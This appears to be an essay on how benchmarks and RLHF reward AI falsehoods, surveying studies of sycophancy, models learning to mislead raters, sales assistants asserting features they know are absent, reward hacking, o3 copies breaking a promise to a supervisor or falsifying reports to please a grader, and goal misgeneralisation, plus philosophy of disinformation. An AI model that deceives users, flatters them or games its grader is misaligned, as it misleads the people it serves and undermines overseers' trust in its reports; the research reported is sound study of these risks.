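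"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten well-known benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its scale may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. A benchmark is not a training objective, but developers want high scores, and under right-or-wrong marking a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. This argument is based on incentives rather than an experiment.

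A language model can benefit from guessing without fooling the grader, which has the answer key and gives no points for wrong guesses. Habitual guessing still raises the model's total score, because some guesses are right and the wrong ones lose no points.

### When the judge is a person

Many requests have no answer key. For these, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

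probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If people prefer A 73% of the time, A's reward is 1 point higher than the alternative's. Finally, developers adjust the language model to raise its average reward while keeping it close to the version they started with.

Much like the discriminator in a GAN, the reward model supplies the training signal, and training favours outputs it scores highly. Developers often keep the reward model fixed while they train the language model, which gives it the same weakness as the frozen discriminator that rewarded overlong answers. Unlike a discriminator, it estimates whether a person would approve of an output, and approval can depend on what the person believes.

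The clearest example comes from the method's early history. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained game players and simulated robots on people's choices between short clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). One of the robots was the hand that only appeared to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that about 900 such choices were enough to teach another simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognise. The grasp was harder to recognise because, as Dharna and colleagues note, the evaluators saw it from a single viewpoint. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth.

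A rater's taste can distort judgments of text, much as a bad camera angle can distort what a rater sees. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. They may also prefer answers that agree with the person who asked.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when that second preference makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. In the paper's idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities. Agreement with falsehoods rises exactly when the average value of e^(β × reward) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections.

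Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, all agreeing answers earn 1 point more than all corrections, and β is 1. The trained model will then agree 73% of the time, just as often as the raters preferred agreement. At β = 3, it will agree 95% of the time, so stronger training can turn a moderate preference among raters into almost constant agreement by the model. A model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time will agree about 3% of the time at β = 1 and 17% at β = 3, which suggests that strongly favoring its own answer at the start gives a model some protection. However, at high β, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make the model agree most of the time even if corrections score better on average.

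Shapira and colleagues found experimentally that reward gaps of this sort were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep agreement with false beliefs from rising above its starting level. They also contrast this problem with graded tasks, where a proof checker that gave false proofs higher marks would have a bug, whereas a reward model that scores agreeable falsehoods higher may be working perfectly, in that it predicts what people chose.

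### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

Agreement is fairly easy to spot. It would be more worrying if RLHF made wrong answers harder for people to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models of about 7 billion parameters each.

One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. One training run used a reward model specific to that task, and another used a general reward model built from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because pilot evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers, with access to the passage and three minutes for each answer.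 Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The trained reading model produced invented statistics and more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the few tests the evaluators ran. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

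These figures became a standard illustration of the dangers of RLHF, but they need a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model in the reading task never received the passage, only the question, the two options and the model's argument. The model being trained was given a passage cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

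They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both networks the full passage and switching to a newer language model that could read it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer went up at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of correctness. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but it may not fully explain why the reward originally rose as correctness fell.

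Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judgments. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the experiment shows little about how strong that incentive is under ordinary RLHF. Wen's side replied that the experiment was designed to use judges with limited information.

Both may be partly right. If the judge has no access to the passage, truth can't affect the reward, which leaves little to reward besides a persuasive manner. The experiment is decent evidence of what training does under that condition, but it does little to show that the condition is normal. A rater without medical training who compares two medical answers is in a somewhat similar position, though probably a better one.

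### Training to please customers and crowds

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that closely resembles Case C's sales assistant. In a simulated marketplace, a buyer could see only prices and had to ask the assistant about everything else. For the cheapest of three products, the study varied the assistant's information about the feature the buyer wanted. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small open model, claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

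| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last row is hard to attribute to ignorance, since the assistant had information showing that its claim was false. Liang and colleagues tested whether training had scrambled that information. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same features and used the probability of its answer as a measure of what it "believed". Those probabilities deteriorated much less than the claims did. The model still had the information, but its sales claims no longer depended much on it.

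Their "Bullshit Index", named after the philosophical term for speech that is indifferent to truth, measures this. It equals 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the model's measured beliefs and its explicit claims. A model that always asserts what it believes scores 0, and so does one that always asserts the opposite, because in both cases the claims depend on the beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. That fits the table, where RLHF pushed claims towards "yes" in every row, including the one where "yes" was correct.

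True statements caused some of the damage. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading talk reduced the value buyers got from their decisions. For paltering, or using true statements to mislead, the estimated loss grew from 0.49 to 0.89 after training. Checking each sentence against the product sheet would not reveal paltering.

The study is limited because its training results come from small Llama models and another language model sorted the replies into categories. The reward is also flawed because it measures a buyer's immediate satisfaction. A model can be rewarded for falsely saying that a product is waterproof, since the buyer is satisfied before using it in the rain.

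In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for the approval of an audience rather than a single customer. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, each chose between two versions, and training made the majority's choice more probable. In a variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The audience saw only the messages, not the product description or news article they were based on, so it had little way to favour the accurate one.

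False content increased in most settings. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing what El and Zou call disinformation went from 1.66% to 4.79% in the second variant, a relative increase of 188.6% that is widely quoted. The share in Llama's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though they also became more popular. El and Zou compared each post with its source article and did not test for intent, so "misinformation" would be the better word.

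There is only weak evidence that the falsehoods won the audience over. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of sales pitches, participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. Yet in the main test, the share of that model's pitches containing misrepresentation had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%. So small an increase can hardly account for the lead, so most of the gain must have come from pitches that the check did not flag.

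Some falsehoods may serve the training objective, while others look like mistakes. One trained model added that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", a detail that was not in the product description but might well appeal to shoppers. In another example, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. This looks like a plain mistake, because such a small increase seems unlikely to attract more readers.

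### Would it pay if nobody believed it?

These experiments all count false statements, but the statements relate differently to the objective. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether a statement would have scored just as well if the judge had known it was false.

The question of intent hardly arises for the invented birthday, because the true date would have had a lower loss. The model produced a false date only because its training data didn't contain enough information to predict the right one. More data can reduce this kind of error, and so can scoring that makes abstaining worthwhile.

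Training rewards other falsehoods whether or not anyone believes them. Repeating the myth that red enrages bulls lowers a model's pretraining loss because the sentence is common in the training data. A script that runs two simple tests rewards a faulty program that passes them. Guessing on a benchmark is similar, although the gain comes from the policy of guessing rather than from each false answer. A better-informed audience would not change these incentives, so developers have to change the data or the scoring.

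The robot hand's score did depend on belief, because people would have chosen the other clip had they known better. A false answer that persuades a rater earns reward in the same way. Informing the judge better removes that reward, as the white lines did for the robot hand and the full passage seems to have done for the reading model. With a reward model, belief affects the score indirectly, because the network gives high scores to answers like the ones that convinced people when they made the original comparisons.

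A rater may choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake because they share the mistake, or because they know the answer is wrong but think it is kinder. The reward model receives the same training signal in either case.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, make a similar point using a chatbot that falsely claims a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts, it may be agreeing with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve. All three produce the same sentence. The third explanation requires more than a reward that depends on the user's belief, because it concerns what the model itself is pursuing. Shi and colleagues accept it only with evidence that the system represents misleading someone as useful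 and chooses its words for that reason. For now, they class the exploitation of flawed rewards as a side effect of training.

The sentence alone therefore can't show why the assistant in case C called the jacket waterproof, but varying the product sheet can test whether missing information explains it. If the assistant says "waterproof" only when the sheet doesn't mention waterproofing, it may be guessing. If it says so when the sheet reads "not waterproof", missing information doesn't explain the claim. Liang and colleagues' model made equivalent false claims about the products in their study about two times in three.

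## Does a trained model aim at what it was trained for?

After training on customer satisfaction, the shopping assistant in Liang and colleagues' experiment often claimed features that its information showed the product lacked. The experiment shows only that such claims earned reward, not that the assistant was trying to please its customers. We need a further argument to conclude that a model is now trying to do what its developers trained it to do.

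### Base objective and mesa-objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a bottle cap to illustrate the difference between what something was designed to do and what it aims at. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. In their terms, it has a purpose but no goal. They think the same is generally true of image classifiers, which training makes accurate without making them pursue accuracy.

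If training happened to produce a neural network that plans, that network, unlike a bottle cap, would compare possible outputs and pick whichever scored best by some criterion represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call that criterion the mesa-objective, from the Greek for "below", and the training objective the base objective. Programmers write only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance in training.

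Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. Two objectives could describe what it has learned:

base objective = 1 for reaching a door, 0 otherwise

alternative = 1 for reaching something red, 0 otherwise

If every door in training is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both get a perfect score, so the reward doesn't favour one objective over the other. Finding out which one an agent learned requires testing it in a maze with blue doors and red things that aren't doors.

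Truth and approval can coincide in the same way. Suppose human raters judged every answer in training correctly. A chatbot that aimed at true answers and one that aimed at approved answers would earn identical rewards, and their answers would differ only later, on questions that people get wrong. A third chatbot might have no aim at all, just habits of phrasing that raters liked.

The definition of a mesa-objective is demanding because it depends on the algorithm a network runs, not on how the network behaves. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the goal an observer would infer from behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to act like a bottle cap. Most experiments on trained models measure behavioural objectives, and showing that anything inside the model corresponds to them takes more work.

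### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers have seen the red-door thought experiment play out in practice. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite an agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, but that learned to run to the right instead. Language models can make a similar mistake on multiple-choice questions. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training models on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward went only to correct answers, but the models came to pursue the position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the shift, though unevenly.

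Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such goals more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with a different object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which one it reached first.

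The agents' choices between two objects were fairly consistent, although nothing in the training specified what to do with two. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, much like a chess rating. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first round of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. An agent's behaviour may therefore reflect an objective that its developers stopped using some time ago. The same may be true of chatbots, which go through several stages of training with different objectives, but they are very different from agents in a small maze.

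Some of the mismatch comes from training on average reward. If the red object is the door in all but one of a thousand training mazes, an agent that always heads for red objects loses at most a thousandth of the average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares this with training on regret, the gap between an agent's score in an environment and the best possible score there. A training method that searches for the environments with the largest regret will tend to find that one maze. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than training on random environments, though they did not always find the ideal policy. For chatbots, this approach would mean searching for questions where raters approve of false answers, which is difficult when the raters can't tell that the answers are false.

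### Is reward what a model seeks?

In these examples the agent pursued something that went along with reward. Another possibility is that it pursues the reward itself. Alex Turner argued against expecting this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay that researchers still argue about. The argument applies mainly to policy-gradient methods, which are also common in training language models. In their simplest form, each update is

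change in parameters = step size × reward × slope of log(probability of the action taken)

The reward multiplies the change to the network. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The formula doesn't require the network to receive the reward as an input or to represent it.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the update strengthens whatever computations led from seeing rubbish to picking it up. The update would strengthen "do what gets the button pressed" only if such a computation was already influencing the robot. The robot may later learn what the button does. If it already aims to clear rubbish, it has a reason not to seize the button, since rewarding itself for pressing buttons would make it stop clearing rubbish.

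Turner argues that selecting models for high reward need not produce models that want reward, because it equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, a robot that cares about putting rubbish in the bin does just as well as one that cares about reward. Turner also cites evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the number of copies of one's genes in later generations) but produced people who mostly don't care about it.

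Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, replied beneath the essay that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world will do better by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. Over time, training should therefore favour models that choose actions this way. His argument is strongest where reward and task do not match perfectly. Lukas Finnveden added that, with human feedback, a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the human will rate highly. This case matters most for misinformation, because human approval does not always match the truth.

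Steve Byrnes defended part of Turner's position by pointing out that the order of events matters, because an agent whose early experience made it care about the task may avoid exploring the actions that would have taught it to care about reward. The learning algorithm matters too. A later forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is plainly true of a program that predicts the total reward of every available plan and then carries out the best one, since it is built to seek reward. Turner later restricted the essay to policy-gradient methods without such planning.

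### How far evolution helps

Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an example. Evolution is the base optimiser, human brains are mesa-optimisers, and a couple who decide not to have children are pursuing their own objective at the expense of evolution's. This works as a counterexample because it shows that selecting for X does not always produce something that aims at X.

The analogy with evolution is much weaker as a prediction about AI. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Evolution acts on a population of genomes over many generations, and each genome builds a brain that then does its own learning from hunger, pain and company. Gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce the behaviour, step by step. Christiano makes a related point about Turner's use of human psychology, arguing that so much goes on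 in a brain besides a search for reward that people's failure to maximise it is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does by itself.

Language models also differ from our ancestors, who could not have aimed at inclusive genetic fitness because nobody had the concept. A model has usually been trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that the essay had not analysed that situation, and has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely, because training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there.

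### Testing whether a model follows the grader

High training scores don't establish that a model aims at what it was trained for. Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes several different models that would all score as well as possible. One seeks reward. Another has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well so that its developers will release it. A third has a set of local motives that together happen to cover every training task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds aims that are similar to seeking reward. Reward-seeking is a plausible outcome partly because it is a simple goal, but many of these similar aims are also simple.

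To tell such models apart, Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed about their graders. They used copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at several points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy, each on a different set of invented memos, articles and reports. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished by any means. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, but not how AI models behave, so that the models would have no example to copy.

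Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although using that tool was the way to complete its coding task. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

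Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern when models had to decide whether to falsify a report. They also tested trivial choices, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little. But the growth was small or uncertain on some of those sets.

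To check the method, they trained three versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership, and then tested whether the method could tell them apart. It mostly could, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four task sets. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version rather than to the test.

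This is the best evidence so far against Turner's prediction. Turner defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. When the late copy of o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though that made the task harder or impossible to finish. However, the test does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. These copies also had no safety training, so they do not show how the released o3, which did, would behave. Turner is still right that reward is not by definition a model's aim, and the early copy responded to the grader much less.

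Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished training environments that were easier to cheat from those that were harder to cheat. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A representation that helps produce behaviour is closer to a mesa-objective than a pattern in behaviour alone, but it does not show that the model searches for outputs the grader would like.

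### Butlin's criterion: learning from consequences

These disputes are about which goal a model has. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin first asks what it takes to have any goal at all. He argues that reinforcement learning produces agents, but that supervised learning, in which each training example comes with its correct output, does not.

Butlin begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour a system has learned to produce in response to some feature of its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets is acting in this sense. So is AlexNet, an image classifier that learned to output "panda" in response to pictures of pandas, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

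What AlexNet lacks, in Butlin's view, is any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. Labelling one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the output helps to determine the next input, and the learner must exploit this to do well over a whole episode. Q-learning, a standard method, shows how. The learner keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from each action in each situation, and corrects it by

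error = reward + γ × (Q of the best next action) − (Q of this action)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose that picking up a key earns nothing and opening a door with it earns 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction moves an estimate by half the error. The first time the learner opens the door, the error is 10, and the estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. The learner comes to pick up keys because of what it can do afterwards.

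Butlin defines an agent as a system whose outputs result from learning that is sensitive to consequences in this way. On this definition, a system remains an agent after its developers freeze its parameters, because its outputs still result from that learning. But a system that learns to copy everything an agent does through supervised learning is not an agent, because its own learning was not sensitive to consequences.

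The claim about copies is hard to accept here. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, as Ye and colleagues did with GPT-5-Chat. If the larger model had learned to mislead customers to increase sales, the copy would mislead them in the same way, and it would make sense to predict both models' statements in the same way. Butlin would answer that a system's behaviour can be correctly judged by a goal only because of the system's history, just as a perfect counterfeit is a counterfeit because of its history. Butlin also says that this is not an account of having a goal in mind, so a system could be an agent in this sense without meaning anything by what it does.

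### Kenton's criterion: would it have adapted?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way, and proposes this as a test that an experimenter can run.

They imagine a mouse between two squares on an icy floor. 75% of the time it ends up on the square it chose, and 25% of the time it slips to the other one. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to find out, the mouse will start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, however well it blocks the water, because it won't change shape if the pipe gets wider.

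A thermostat is harder to classify. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before and make the room colder. If its designers had known, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with its design process is. Similarly, they consider the process of training a model an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but they disagree with Butlin in holding that the frozen policy in general is not.

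Their test can also separate the effects a system aims at from those it merely has, by changing one effect at a time and checking whether the system's behaviour adapts.

### Three kinds of model

Butlin gives a verdict on models that only predict the next word, and Kenton and colleagues give one on trained policies in general. The other verdicts in this table come from applying the two criteria to systems that neither paper discusses.

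| System | Did it learn from its outputs' effects on later inputs? (Butlin) | Would it adapt if its outputs had different effects? (Kenton) |
|---|---|---|
| GAN generator | No | The training would; the finished generator would not |
| Next-token predictor | No | The training would adapt to a different loss; the finished model in general would not |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning over many steps | Yes | The training would; the finished model might, if it can read about the change |

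Goodfellow calls the generator's learning a "strange kind of reinforcement learning". Like a reinforcement learner, the generator learns from a score rather than from correct answers. But its images do not influence its later inputs, which are random numbers. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) shows that GANs fit a standard form of reinforcement learning only in an environment where the actor cannot affect the reward. A generated image does have one delayed effect, because the discriminator learns from it and will score later images differently. The usual training step does not account for this because it treats the discriminator as fixed.

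Kenton's test shows that the generator's training in case A depends on the discriminator's scores and not on how people react to the faces. If the discriminator began to give high scores to blue faces, training would turn the generator's faces blue, but it would produce exactly the same generator if people on LinkedIn stopped trusting profile pictures.

Next-token prediction gives a similar result for case B. During pretraining, the next word comes from the document regardless of what the model predicted. Butlin notes that after release, a model's words become part of its input, so being able to set up later words could then be useful, but the model had no way to learn this in pretraining. Changing the loss function would have changed the model, but it would have been the same however people reacted to reading an invented conviction.

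Reinforcement learning over many steps meets Butlin's requirement for agency. A model that searches the web, runs code and receives a reward at the end gets credit for early steps that made later ones possible. RLHF on single answers is a borderline case because it depends on what counts as an output. If the output is the whole answer, it has no effect on the next question, and the model resembles a system choosing between slot machines, which Butlin does not count as an agent. If each token is an output, every token changes the input for the next one, and the reward at the end depends on the answer they produce. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, an early model of this type, but does not classify it.

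A language model also complicates Kenton and colleagues' view of frozen policies, because it can adapt to new information without its parameters changing. Suppose the shop in case C trains its assistant on whole conversations and rewards it when the buyer pays. Later, someone tells the finished assistant that the buyer has already paid and can't return the jacket, so a false answer can no longer lead to a sale. If the assistant still says that the jacket is waterproof, it may only have a habit of making a claim that used to lead to sales. If it becomes accurate whenever no sale is at stake, its false claims depend on their effect on the buyer's decision, and "trying to sell" becomes a reasonable description of the model itself.

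## Can a generated falsehood be disinformation if nobody meant to mislead?

A buyer who is wrongly told that a jacket is waterproof gets just as wet whether the assistant was trying to sell it or only repeating a habit. But "disinformation" normally means content that someone spreads in order to mislead, so we could not apply the word to case C until we had found someone with that aim. Several philosophers think this requirement is a mistake. Much of their evidence comes from animals, which often mislead each other without being able to form intentions about what other animals believe.

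### False alarms

In many species, an animal that sees a predator gives an alarm call, and others of its kind run away. Fallis (2015) reports in *What Is Disinformation?* that roughly 10% to 15% of these calls come when there is no imminent threat. The others still run, and the caller eats the food they leave behind. Some primates may understand that another animal can have a false belief, but birds and squirrels probably just learn that a certain noise leads to abandoned food.

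The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed in 2010 that a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation, the sender uses it systematically, and it benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Skyrms defined misinformation using probabilities. The information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* is

I(m, q) = log₂(P(q given m) / P(q))

A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Suppose a call raises the probability that a hawk is nearby from 10% to 80%. The call carries log₂(80/10) = 3 bits of information about the hawk, and if there is no hawk, those 3 bits are misinformation. The definition doesn't mention beliefs or intentions, so it could apply even to signals between bacteria.

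Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept the general idea behind Skyrms's definition of misinformation but argue that the definition is too broad. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn over a cup that turns out to be empty. The probability for each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so the probability of a false state has gone up, and by Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation, even though you have plainly learned something. Fallis and Lewis would call a signal misleading only if it made the probabilities as a whole less accurate, although there is no agreed way to measure that when there are more than two possibilities.

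Awkwardly, their correction means that a standard example of animal deception can stop counting as deception. A female *Photuris* firefly imitates the mating flash of another species, *Photinus*, and eats the males that respond. Once the two species have settled into a stable pattern, the flash indicates that one kind of female or the other is nearby, without changing the odds between them. Like the empty cup, it only rules out a possibility, in this case that neither is there. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the flash is then "sneaky" but no longer deceptive. The ideal discriminator in a GAN is much like the male firefly, since its output of 0.5 gives the correct odds, but people looking at profile pictures are rarely so well calibrated.

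Their other objection is to Skyrms's test for benefit, which compares what the sender gets with what it would have got if the receiver had known the truth. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points, and it would have earned 0 if the receiver had known the truth. But a third signal, which gives the receiver no information, would have earned it 12, and the sender averages 4.5 in that situation. Since the misleading signal does worse than average, selection would make it rarer. The sender benefits in Skyrms's sense, but the benefit doesn't explain why it uses the signal, and that use may be accidental.

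The same problem arises with chatbots. A company might gain from a false answer that keeps a user talking, even though that gain played no part in producing the answer.

### The function of misleading

Fallis defines disinformation as "misleading information that has the function of misleading someone". By "misleading" he means likely to create false beliefs, even if nobody is fooled in a given case. He includes function to separate disinformation from information that misleads by accident, and he arrives at this requirement by looking for cases that simpler definitions get wrong.

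Requiring intent makes the definition of disinformation too narrow. It excludes false alarms and, more importantly, the claims of sincere conspiracy theorists, who believe what they say and don't mean to mislead anybody. But websites that promote such theories attract readers who find them convincing, and this keeps the theories in circulation.

A definition based on benefit is too narrow for different reasons. The receiver need not lose anything, since falsely telling a friend "You look great!" may be a kindness. The sender need not gain anything either. Patients who lie to their doctors about diet or medication to avoid embarrassment intend to mislead them, but may get the wrong treatment as a result.

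Fallis defines disinformation as misleading content that has the function of misleading. He worries that defining it as misleading content that is either intended to mislead or beneficial to its source would describe two separate things, so he tries to unite them through function. A chair gets its function from a designer and a heart from evolution. Similarly, a lie has the function of misleading because the liar intends it to mislead, and a false alarm has that function because misleading others systematically benefits the caller. Fallis concedes in a note that the two kinds of function may not share a single analysis, in which case his definition would again have two separate parts.

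His discussion of satire is especially useful for thinking about chatbots. *The Onion* publishes invented news stories, and some people believe them. Iran's state news agency once reported the results of a fake *Onion* poll. The editors know this happens, and they gain from publishing falsehoods because the stories attract readers. But readers come because the stories are funny, not because they are convincing, so the false beliefs are an accident and the stories are not disinformation. They could become disinformation if the editors seriously defended them as accurate, or perhaps if the editors saw that people were mistaken and passed up a chance to correct them. The invented conviction in case B could likewise become disinformation if the company learned about it and did nothing.

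Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, also rely on function but drop benefit. On their account, something is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation or to keep someone from acquiring information, and it succeeds. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator is making an error rather than deceiving. Alarm calls exist because they were accurate often enough, so causing false alarms is not their function.

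Dropping the benefit requirement makes the account easier to apply to machines, because it is hard to say what would benefit a chatbot. Artiga and Paternotte admit they found no real animal whose deception harms itself or helps its target. They rely on human white lies and invented cases, such as an animal that uses an old alarm call to warn its relatives about a new predator. The call is false and draws attention to the caller, but it makes the relatives flee in a way that is better than staying put.

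They also argue that a recent history of selection is enough to give a trait a function. A sudden mutation that made part of a population misuse a signal would not be enough. It would be more like a collective error, at least until the misuse began to spread because of its effects. If training works similarly, the first false claim a model happens to produce is only an error. But if a rater believes the claim and rewards it, making similar claims more likely, the later claims may have the function of misleading.

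### Simion's vaccine machine

The philosopher Mona Simion thinks that a claim can be disinformation without even having the function of misleading. In a 2023 counterexample, Simion imagines a black-box AI, one whose workings are opaque, that learns to spread false claims about Covid vaccines widely and systematically, though its designer didn't intend this. Simion argues that the claims don't have the function of misleading either, because nobody designed the AI to make them and making them benefits neither the AI nor any human user. Simion thinks the AI is still spreading disinformation.

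Simion proposes that disinformation is content with a disposition to create or increase ignorance in its audience under normal conditions. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami, in *Disinformation as weaponised ignorance* (2026), compare this account with Fallis's case by case. In its formal version, a message *r* disinforms an audience about a true claim *p* if

P(p given r) < P(p)

Here P is the probability that the audience's available evidence gives to the claim. If that evidence makes it 95% likely that a safe vaccine is safe, and a message lowers that to 80%, the message is disinformation even if everyone still trusts the vaccine. A true message can also be disinformation. Simion describes a village journalist who is too easily impressed by scientific disagreement and reports, correctly, that some scientists have doubts about climate change. The villagers then hesitate to believe the experts. Simion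 counts the report as disinformation, although the journalist meant no harm.

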